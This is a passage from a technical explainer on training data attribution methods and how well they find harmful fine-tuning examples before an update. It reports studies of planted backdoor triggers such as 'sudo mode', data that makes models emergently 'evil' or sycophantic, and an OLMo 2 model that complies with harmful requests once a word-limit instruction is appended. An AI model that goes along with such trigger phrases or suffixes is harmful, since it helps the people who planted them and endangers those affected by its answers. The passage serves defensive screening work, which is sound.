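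That other question also depends on a change to the Hessian. In neural networks the Hessian often has negative curvature in some directions, so Bae and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton matrix instead. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the weights. For the usual losses it has no negative curvature, so any amount of damping makes it invertible. With the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping, the influence function approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a candidate $z$ with a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, this is the set of weights that minimises

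$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;+\; \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ denotes the weights when training stopped, whether or not they were at a minimum, and $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's output on training example $i$. Bae and colleagues write the objective for removing an example, so their second term has a minus sign.

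The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss on example $i$ above its tangent line at the current prediction. For the usual language-model loss, minimising this term is the same as training the model to reproduce its current predictions. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.9. The penalty is 0.037 if that probability falls to 0.8 and 0.021 if it rises to 0.95, even though the rise would lower the ordinary training loss.

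The second term is the loss on the candidate, which pulls the weights towards fitting that candidate. The third term penalises distance from the current weights, and its strength $\lambda$ is the damping.

To test the claim, the team trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed random training images one at a time. They compared the influence function's predictions with the results of retraining from scratch, of retraining from the trained weights, and of minimising the PBRF objective. These are the Spearman correlations:

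| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiments used only 20 removals for each network, so the individual figures are rough, but the influence function clearly tracks the PBRF much better than it tracks either kind of retraining.

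Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can replace retraining as the standard for judging influence functions, because it still identifies influential and mislabelled examples. That may be enough for debugging a dataset, but a developer who screens data wants to know what the next update will do to the model. Close agreement with the PBRF shows only that the calculation is accurate, not that dropping the top-scoring candidates would make the model safer.

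The weekly assistant's next update starts from its current weights, so the gap between starting there and starting from scratch doesn't matter for this screen. The two terms that hold the model in place matter more, because ordinary fine-tuning has neither. It lowers the loss on the new conversations and lets everything else change. A score based on the PBRF estimates what would happen if the model learned a little from one conversation and otherwise stayed the same, so it will probably miss harm that appears only after the model has changed a lot. That would fit Reddy and colleagues' result with insecure code, where gradients from before fine-tuning could not identify the bad examples in one model.

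The PBRF should be closer to real training when the update is short. Earlier work on simple loss functions found that stopping early has a similar effect to penalizing distance, so Bae and colleagues suggest reading the proximity term as a limit on the number of steps. Candidate A in the two-weight example fits this reading, since its score had the right sign for a short update when damping was strong and for a long update when damping was weak. A developer could therefore try to choose $\lambda$ to match the length of the planned update, as well as to keep the calculation stable.

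### One example against random variation

Training the same model twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Fine-tuning starts from fixed weights, but the order still varies. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example would change that distribution.

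They argue that the leave-one-out effect is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose that removing one conversation raises the average loss on a harmful answer by 0.001, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across otherwise identical runs. To detect the effect at two standard errors, the company would need about 20,000 runs with the conversation and another 20,000 without it. A single pair of runs would mostly measure chance, so a score that exactly predicted the average effect could still have almost no correlation with the retraining results. This may explain part of the poor results on large datasets.

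The scores also vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) compared influence functions, TracIn and a later gradient method called TRAK, and found that all three gave inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changed. It proposes measuring how easily two distributions of gradient similarities can be told apart, one computed with the example in the training data and one without it. In the weekly screen, a conversation just above the cut might have been just below it if last week's data had arrived in a different order. Averaging scores over several runs would help but would require more training.

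A score that estimates a training example's effect on the average across training runs can miss its effect on how much the runs differ. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. This variation matters to a safety team because the company deploys the model from a single run. A conversation that made a badly behaved model slightly more likely, without moving the average much, could get a score close to zero.

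Since the effect of one example is so hard to measure, researchers now usually test scores on groups, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example by dropping a different random 1% each time.
2. Retrain on each subset, preferably several times, and record the average loss on a target example.
3. Predict the same losses from the influence scores, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset.
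4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists, and average it over many target examples.

If the scores rank four subsets as 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them as 1, 3, 2, 4, the LDS is 0.8. A perfect method would have an LDS of 1, and random scores would average 0.

The LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of ordinary data, not how well it finds a few bad examples. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 conversations are harmful. About 90% of the subsets that drop a random 1% would still contain all ten, so the harmful conversations would hardly affect the score. A method's LDS could therefore be a poor guide to how well it ranks those ten. For a screen, AUPRC and the model's behaviour after retraining on filtered data are more direct tests.

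### Adding up the scores of a group

Step 3 of the LDS assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members. This fails even for a simple mean. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5. Adding a 10 raises the mean by 1.5, but adding ten 10s raises it by about 5.4, not 15, because each new 10 raises the mean by less than the one before. The influence function predicts a rise of 1.875 for one 10 and 18.75 for ten, which would put the mean at 21.25, higher than any number in the data.

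Harmful conversations might behave in the same way. If fifty of them teach the model to stop refusing, the first few may cause most of the harm. Removing half of them might then reduce the harm very little, although the scores would predict a reduction of half. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples, so the problem is worse for a screen that drops hundreds of candidates than for one that drops a few.

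A sum also hides disagreement within the group. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, note that an estimated group effect near zero can mean that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel out. They prove that the standard group estimate is a kind of average, the single point that best represents the members' separate weight changes. They then use Bregman information to measure how widely the members spread around that point. For a single target, this is half the variance of the members' influence scores.

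They tested this on a logistic regression, a small network trained on MNIST and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, removing 100 random groups of the same size from each model's training data. The estimates tended to have larger errors for groups with more spread. They also divided each group into two clusters and adjusted the weight of each cluster, taking into account the curvature of the group's own losses. This improved the predictions. On the logistic regression, the predictions explained a 0.945 share of the variation ($R^2$), compared with 0.891 for the same correction without clusters.

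The plain sum still ranked the groups accurately in these tests, but Choi and colleagues used the PBRF as their reference. Agreement with actual retraining is much worse. Basu and colleagues had tested groups of various sizes with a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST and found correlations between 0.01 and 0.21.

For the weekly assistant, it is better to score conversations individually than by user or source, because a user who contributes twenty conversations that weaken refusals and twenty that strengthen them could have a total near zero. But once the company removes the twenty that weaken refusals, the scores of the remaining conversations no longer apply to the dataset it will train on.

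### A test on fine-tuned language models

The networks in these studies were small, and most of them classified images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the scores on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, chat models with about seven billion weights each. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. After this update, they searched the fine-tuning data for the examples behind a given answer.

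They compared four scores: two influence functions that approximate the inverse Hessian differently (LiSSA and DataInf), gradient similarity, and representation similarity. They reported accuracy, which is how often the top-ranked training example was of the right kind, and coverage. If there are 20 examples of the right kind, coverage is the share of them in the top 20.

The first task mixed 20 harmful request-answer pairs with varying numbers of ordinary ones. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the attack success rate from 0.24% to 90.48% for Llama and from 0% to 90.35% for Mistral. When harmful pairs made up half of the data, the influence functions and gradient similarity ranked a harmful pair first in 82.5% to 95% of cases. When harmful pairs made up 8%, that rate fell to 0.1% to 7.3% for Llama and 10% to 21.2% for Mistral. Representation similarity stayed at 96% or above.

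The second task tested whether the scores could match an answer to training examples of the same category, such as the same emotion, grammatical change or kind of sum. For Llama, representation similarity had an accuracy of 88.5% on emotions and 100% on grammar, while the other scores ranged from 26.7% to 33.2% on emotions and from 14% to 39% on grammar. Every method reached at least 98% on the sums. Sharing a category doesn't prove that a training example influenced the answer, so the team also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. The examples selected by representation similarity produced better models on emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well on the sums.

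In the third task they planted backdoors with triggers such as "sudo mode" at the end of harmful requests, then looked for training examples with the same trigger as a given test request. These are the accuracies:

| Score | Llama, 1 trigger | Llama, 3 triggers | Llama, 5 triggers | Mistral, 1 trigger | Mistral, 3 triggers | Mistral, 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 72% | 32.7% | 42.6% | 82% | 39% | 20% |
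| LiSSA | 72% | 37% | 42.6% | 82% | 39% | 20% |
| DataInf | 73% | 52% | 26% | 79% | 31% | 16.3% |
| Representation similarity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

Representation similarity clearly performs best, but two details matter for a screen. First, the backdoor test starts from a request containing the trigger, which a developer who has not yet trained on the data usually doesn't know. Second, the high accuracies are for the top-ranked example only. When harmful pairs made up 8% of the data, representation similarity had a coverage of 51.3% for Llama but only 16.1% for Mistral, where the other scores had about 10%. Dropping the top 20 examples from the Mistral data would therefore have left most of the harmful pairs in place.

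One of Li and colleagues' three explanations for the failure of influence functions is that the Hessian correction does almost nothing in a large model. They argue that the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. With damping, its inverse is then nearly the same in every direction, and the influence function reduces to gradient similarity. This fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA and gradient similarity. But the argument only covers directions in which the loss is flat, and gradients tend to point along the curved ones. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the target gradient lay almost entirely in the curved directions. A more likely explanation is that the damping is large compared with the curvature, which would also reduce the influence function to gradient similarity.

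The paper's next explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of influence scores was low and unstable during training, while representation similarity did well throughout.

Their most fundamental objection is that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful data moved the weights a distance of 0.13 and raised the attack success rate by about 91 percentage points, while fine-tuning on harmless data moved them the same distance and raised it by 0.24 points. But these distances don't capture direction, which an influence score takes into account by multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the target behaviour. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, which means the two changes were almost at right angles, so a score could in principle detect the difference.

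The decline in accuracy as harmful pairs become rarer may have a simpler cause. A dot product scales with the size of both gradients, so an ordinary example with an unusually large gradient can rank first, and this becomes more likely as the number of ordinary examples grows. Using cosine similarity instead, as Xia and colleagues do, would reduce the problem.

Newer results are mixed. Filtering by gradient-based scores produced safer models in tests by Reddy and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, but retraining tests by Luo and colleagues often contradicted the scores. Gradient scores seem useful for finding examples whose effects resemble the target behaviour, even if they are poor at predicting what happens when a developer changes the data in other ways.

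### Following the whole training run

Unrolled differentiation, unlike the influence function, follows the run that actually happened and calculates how a slightly larger weight on one example would have changed each step. If $\Delta_t$ is the shift in the weights at step $t$ per unit of extra weight on example $z$, then for plain gradient descent

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t \;-\; \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\mathbb{1}[z\in B_t]\; g_z(\theta_t)$$

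Here $B_t$ is the batch of $b$ examples at step $t$, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch, and $\mathbb{1}[z\in B_t]$ is 1 if $z$ is in the batch and 0 if not. The last term is the change to the weights from training on $z$ at step $t$. The first term carries earlier changes forward and shrinks them in the directions where the loss curves upwards. TracIn adds up the changes without accounting for how later steps alter them. The step-by-step calculation for candidate A was a very small case of unrolled differentiation.

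Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, as training goes on, this shift converges to the one the influence function gives, except for a component in the directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that the learning rate decays suitably and that training settles into a local minimum, but it doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss. In a small regression task, the two sets of predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. This result justifies the influence function better than the original derivation does, but only for long runs, and a weekly fine-tuning run may be too short.

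Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report that unrolled differentiation tends to work better than influence functions in experiments, but a naive version has to compute and store a Hessian at every training step. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse proposed in 2024, reduces the computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

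Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid this approximation. They give every training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is left out. They also fix everything random about training, including the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the final loss on a target is a definite function $f(w)$ of these weights. An algorithm called REPLAY then goes back through the training steps and computes the exact derivative of $f$ with respect to every $w_i$, which is known as the metagradient. The predicted loss without a set $S$ of examples is

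$$\hat f = f(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

where $f(\mathbf{1})$ is the loss after training on everything.

This method still adds up individual effects, but each one is exact for a very small change in that example's weight. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, its predictions of the loss after dropping random 1% subsets had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than random guessing.

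Two conditions help to explain these figures. First, the tests concern what would have happened to one particular model with the same random choices, whereas the older methods predict an average over many runs. Second, the training procedure must be smooth, which roughly means that doubling a small extra weight on an example doubles its effect. Many standard procedures are not smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom say that a developer can often build a smooth version.

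SOURCE and MAGIC are hard to use for a screen because both need a training run to differentiate through. The company could hold a rehearsal, in which it trains a copy of the assistant on all of this week's conversations and computes the metagradient for a target set of harmful answers. It would then drop the conversations that contribute most and run the real update. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that a metagradient takes about as much compute as training, and one metagradient predicts the effect of removing any subset. With a single averaged target, the rehearsal, the metagradient and the real update would together take roughly the compute of three training runs. The company could use the same random seed in the rehearsal and the real update to match Ilyas and Engstrom's setting. But the published accuracy was measured by dropping random examples, so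 it may not hold when the company drops the worst conversations all at once.

The rehearsal copy would still have trained on unchecked data. In principle, the company could avoid this by rehearsing on conversations it already trusts and placing the candidates in the batches with a weight of 0. The candidates would then have no effect on the copy, but the derivative with respect to their weights would still estimate the effect of adding a little of each. The figures of 0.96 and 0.97 don't measure the accuracy of such scores, because those tests removed examples that had been part of the run. A candidate's effect at full weight could also be much larger than the derivative at zero suggests.

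## What a high influence score says about a piece of text

Even an accurate influence score can flag harmless text, because it predicts the loss on particular target texts, and that loss depends on their length, layout and typical opening as well as their subject and tone. Suppose all the harmful answers in the company's target set are numbered lists. Training on a recipe written as a numbered list makes the model slightly better at numbered lists, which lowers the loss on the harmful answers too. The recipe then gets a positive score, though dropping it might do nothing for safety.

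### Format against subject matter

Researchers disagree about how much of a score comes from such surface features. Xia and colleagues claimed that their LESS scores pick out examples that use the right reasoning skills, while Yihan Wang and colleagues found in 2024, on a single dataset, that gradients early in fine-tuning mostly reflect the answer format. Researchers can't settle this with ordinary data because subject and format are correlated. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple choice.

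Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the effects of content and format by rewriting the same questions in different formats. They rewrote five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science and predicting the output of code, in seven answer formats each. Two formats require a judgement (True/False or Yes/No), four require a choice among four options (labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d), and one requires an answer in JSON, a structured data format. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets could share the questions, the format or neither.

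One comparison of datasets used the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each dataset. It left out the weights that turn words into activations and back, so that two answers couldn't look similar just because they used the same words. The similarity between two datasets was the average cosine between gradients over all pairs of examples from the two.

These raw averages are hard to compare, because the gradient of a single example is noisy and noise pulls the cosine towards zero. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with

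$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

where $\hat c(A,B)$ is the raw average between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within $A$. If the raw average is 0.08 and both datasets have an internal average of 0.2, the corrected value is 0.4. This disattenuated cosine estimates how similar the two datasets' gradients would be without the noise in individual examples.

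Gradient similarity was close to 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same kind of format, close to 0 for the same benchmark in different kinds of format, and −0.001 on average for dataset pairs that shared neither. A maths question answered with a letter and the same question answered in JSON therefore had gradients about as unrelated as those of two different questions in different formats. The ordering was the same in eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights, and at checkpoints from early pretraining to the finished chat model. Kim and colleagues took these gradients without first fine-tuning the models on the 35 datasets, so a screen run before training would face the same problem.

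They also examined the 13,533 examples that LESS selected for each of three target benchmarks, which Xia and colleagues had released. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the selection contained 3.7 times as many letter answers as their share of the pool would predict. Step-by-step reasoning was over-represented 2.4 times in the selection for a reasoning benchmark, and short answers 1.9 times in the selection for a question-answering one. Letter answers still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection, because they were just 0.9% of the pool. The larger shift was in long free-form answers, which fell from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the MMLU selection.

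Kim and colleagues dispute the explanation for LESS's gains but not the gains themselves, since training on examples in the right format often does improve benchmark scores. They note that they used only English question-answering benchmarks, tested JSON as the only structured format, and grouped the formats into kinds themselves. They also didn't retrain any models to see what happens when the whole pool has the same format.

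None of the 35 datasets contained harmful text, so it is unclear how strongly harm shows up in a gradient compared with format. A match on format isn't always a false alarm. He, Xia and Henderson used gradients to select harmless examples that resembled harmful data, and these did far more damage to safety than random ones. Kim and colleagues point out that the selected examples were lists, bullet points and maths questions. The damage may be because refusals have a format of their own, usually a short apology, and training on lists moves the model away from it.

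### Taking a property out of the training data

Kim and colleagues compared gradients without checking what the models had learned from each example. Sindlinger and colleagues did check, with small models that they trained from scratch. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Choose a property that particular sentences carry, and remove every sentence that has it from the training text.
2. Train one model on all the text and another on what remains.
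3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since the removed sentences probably taught the model the answer.
4. Score the training sentences for those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

One study tested four grammatical properties and a set of facts. The properties included the agreement of reflexives ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself") and the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The models had the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For the largest model, removing the sentences with "anymore" and similar words cut accuracy on that property from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing facts had much less effect. The model trained on Wikipedia answered 20.5% of the questions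 that its training text could support, and 17.3% after the removal, so only 261 facts were left to test.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity with two influence functions: TrackStar, which estimates the curvature correction from the gradients, and K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer. They used each method, in cosine form, to rank a sample of about five million sentences. For phrases such as "there are few cars", sentences with the property being tested filled up to 86% of the best method's top ten places. That share was at most 51% for "anymore" and for the word order of questions, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, it was 35% with the model trained on general text and 26% with the one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all the grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which takes the least computation, was consistently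 the weakest.

The study also tested BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It found reflexives with 100% precision, matched the best influence score on questions, and did worse on everything else. Reflexives are easy for a keyword search because particular words identify them. For a safety screen, it is worth making the equivalent comparison with a content filter before attributing good results to the gradients.

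These figures come from ranking examples by the difference between the score for the correct sentence and the score for an incorrect twin, such as "the boy hurt herself". Anything that both sentences have in common then cancels out. For facts, questions and "there are" phrases, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results, but for reflexives and "anymore" the twin was essential. The company could build its target set by pairing each harmful answer with a refusal of the same request. The subject would cancel out, but the format wouldn't, because harmful answers are usually long and refusals short. A harmless answer of the same length and layout would be a better twin for cancelling out format.

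Many of the top-ranked sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "him" and "his". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and just 19% mentioned both. This doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. Seeing "Paris" often may make a model prefer it as an answer, and Sindlinger and colleagues checked what the top sentences contained but didn't retrain the model without them.

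More worrying for a screen, 22% of those top sentences had no main verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to cosine similarity. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives a single name in a very short text as much weight as an entire long text. In a weekly screen, one-line messages could therefore rank above a long conversation with one harmful passage in the middle.

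All of these scores were computed after training, on small models trained with one random seed. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose properties that seemed to depend on specific sentences. Harm is less clear-cut than a reflexive, so the precision figures may be too high for a safety screen. However, Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that larger models match examples on more abstract features.

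### Scoring against an internal direction

If the wording of the target texts distorts the score, one option is to replace the loss on them with a measurement inside the model, as *Concept Influence* does. At any layer, the model represents a text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, which researchers can find by subtracting the average activations on responses without the trait from the average on responses with it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found such directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

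Write $v$ for the direction and $a(x,\theta)$ for the activations on a text $x$. The dot product $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x,\theta)$ then measures how strongly the trait is present. Learning from a candidate $z$ moves the weights by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$, as in the ordinary influence function, so the trait measurement changes in proportion to

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

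The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on $z$ strengthens the trait, which matches the convention used so far.

The method still needs a text $x$ on which to measure the trait. In the experiments, the researchers got $x$ by fine-tuning a model on bad data and collecting its answers. They had another language model rate the answers for the trait and averaged the gradients of $f_v$ over the five worst. They then multiplied the result by an approximate inverse Hessian and by the gradient of each training example. These tests therefore applied the full method only after training. In principle, the company could write its own evil answers for $x$ and run the method on the current weights, but these experiments didn't test that.

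Two much cheaper versions do work before the update. *Concept Influence* derives them from the full formula by dropping one part at a time:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does.
2. Split each gradient into two factors, one for how the loss depends on the activations and one for how the activations depend on the weights. The score becomes $-v^\top M\, \nabla_a L(z)$, where the matrix $M$ describes how a weight change caused by training on $z$ carries over to the activations on $x$.
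3. Replace $M$ with the identity as well. The text $x$ drops out, and the score depends only on whether learning $z$ would push the activations on $z$ itself towards the trait.
4. Estimate that push by subtracting the activations on the model's own answer to the same prompt from the activations on the training answer, and take the dot product with $v$. This is the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already used.
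5. Leave out the model's own answer. What remains is the dot product of $v$ with the activations on the training answer, called the vector filter.

The third step is the biggest simplification because it drops $M$, the only part of the formula that describes how learning one text affects another. Without $M$, the score is a form of representation similarity, and using it to predict a text's effect means assuming that text the model represents as evil will make the model evil.

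Subtracting the measurement of the model's own answer can change the ranking. Suppose the training data contains a villain's monologue that measures 3.0 on the trait and some bad medical advice that measures 1.0. The model's own answers to the same requests would measure 2.8 and −0.5. The vector filter ranks the monologue first. The projection difference is 0.2 for the monologue and 1.5 for the medical advice, so it ranks the advice first. The second ranking is more plausible because the model can already write the monologue and has little to learn from it.

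*Concept Influence* compared these methods with ordinary influence functions on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed some and retrained. A language model then rated the new model for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

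For evil in the Qwen model, the full method beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The versions that needed less compute also did well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with opinions and medical advice. They were less reliable on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. One would expect this from a score without $M$, since wrong sums don't resemble evil text. Results were less uniform elsewhere. Projection difference did best for sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice, and insecure code didn't misalign the Llama model at all.

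The *Concept Influence* summary reports that the Qwen model had an evil score of about 1 after training on the whole insecure-code mixture, and about 10 after training on a subset chosen for high influence. In general, training on only the top 10–20% of examples by influence could make a model more evil than training on everything. However, half of every mixture was bad data, so finding the worst examples was easier than finding ten among 10,000 ordinary conversations would be.

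The researchers also tested whether the new score reduces surface matching. They took a misaligned model's answer about revenge, which recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. They grouped the training data by topic, using features found by a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into more readable parts). The ordinary influence function pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while the new method pointed to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This is one example, but it shows the kind of distraction the method is meant to avoid.

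A test on ordinary data comes closer to the weekly screen. OASST1 is a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, and 2–3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best trade-off. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same 67 on instructions and an evil score of 0.8. The filter needs only the model from before fine-tuning and a direction for the trait, so a developer could have selected these examples before the update. However, the differences in evil score are small on a scale of 100, and part of the improvement may come from training on less data, since evil scores tended to rise with the amount of training data.

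The vector filter and projection difference are also much faster than the full method. They scored 1,000 examples in 57 and 142 seconds respectively, while the full method took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian.

### A harmful behaviour in preference data

The emergent-misalignment datasets contain deliberately bad examples, but *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. It appeared in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the model's training data and intermediate checkpoints. The last stage of training used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected answer, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The 378,341 pairs contained answers from 20 language models, graded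 by GPT-4o.

Before DPO, the 7-billion-weight model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them when they stood alone but sometimes complied when they ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Across 100 answers to each of 120 such requests, 7.6% were harmful, compared with 25% for the 32-billion-weight version. Standard safety tests would miss this because they usually don't add such instructions.

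Xiao and Aranguri traced the behaviour as follows:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful prompts with another language model, and kept 150 on which the model complied only after DPO and only with the added instruction.
2. For each prompt, they took a harmful answer from the model after DPO and a harmless one from the model before it. They fed both through the earlier model and subtracted the average activations at one layer. The average of the 150 differences is the probe.
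3. For each preference pair, they fed the accepted and rejected answers through the same earlier model and subtracted in the same way.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine between their difference and the probe.

To check the second step, they added the probe to the earlier model's activations while it was answering. This raised the rate of harmful answers to requests with an added instruction from 0% to 29%, but had little effect on requests without one. The probe's direction therefore seems to represent this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

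They then changed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training. They either removed the pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected answer became the accepted one. For comparison, they ranked the pairs with a version of LESS adapted to DPO and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each retraining, against 7.63% without any change:

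| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. These are the best results in the table, but switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs cut the behaviour by 35%, so part of the 78% may come from scrambling the preference data in general. Switching that many labels also lowered school maths scores from 72.5% to about 68% with every ranking, while removing pairs barely lowered them.

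The probe was also less effective than the toxicity rating and LESS for a small cut. With 3,000 pairs removed, the toxicity rating and LESS each reduced the behaviour by about half, and the probe reduced it by a third. A company that could drop only 1% of its data would have done better with a language model that reads the text than with the probe. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that LESS got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 removed pairs because gradients are a noisy guide to examples unlike the target. Variation between training runs may also have contributed. Removing 12,000 random pairs made the behaviour slightly more common, and the published confidence intervals cover only the variation between prompts.

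*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account of the same work from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, describes the pairs at either end of the ranking. In the five highest, the prompt asked for a crude or sexual comic story or a poem mocking someone's looks, often with detailed instructions on style. The accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest, the accepted answer refused, even though one of the prompts asked only for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, which would do little harm. The probe seems to respond more to whether an answer complies or refuses than to how much harm it would do.

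A probe of this kind is useful when the behaviour is complying too readily, but it would also flag pairs that teach a model not to refuse harmless requests. After Xiao and Aranguri removed the probe's top 30,000 pairs, the model's refusal rate on a test of safe prompts went from 6.8% to 9.2%, which is within the margin of error but in the expected direction.

The method needs a model that already misbehaves, because Xiao and Aranguri used the model after DPO to select the 150 prompts and produce the harmful answers. The scoring uses only the earlier model's activations. If the company found a bad behaviour after last week's update, it could build a probe for it and use the probe to score this week's candidates before training on them. It could also try writing the harmful answers by hand instead of using a misbehaving model, but Xiao and Aranguri didn't test this. They note that nobody has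 tested the method on ordinary fine-tuning, where each example has only one answer, so there is no rejected answer to subtract. The projection difference solves that problem by using the model's own answer in place of the rejected one.

A company can also sort candidates by source. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each source model's accepted answers fell in the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair in which one of the four models with the highest shares had written either answer. With a variant that compares each pair with the 150 differences separately and keeps the highest cosine, this reduced the behaviour by 85%. It also removed a very large share of the data, since the four models had written the accepted answer in about a quarter of all the pairs.

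All the scores so far require someone to name the behaviour first. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without naming them. They took random user prompts, computed how the model's answer to each had changed during DPO, and compared every change with a random sample of preference pairs. Clustering the resulting table of cosines revealed several habits that DPO had taught the model. It used bold type about six times as often, gave longer replies to greetings, and complied with more harmful requests. Goodfire adds that the harmful cluster mixed general harmful requests with those ending in a formatting instruction, and doesn't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the specific behaviour. The method also needs the updated model, so the company could use it to decide what next week's screen should look for, but not to screen this week's data.

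## What it costs to score every candidate in a large model

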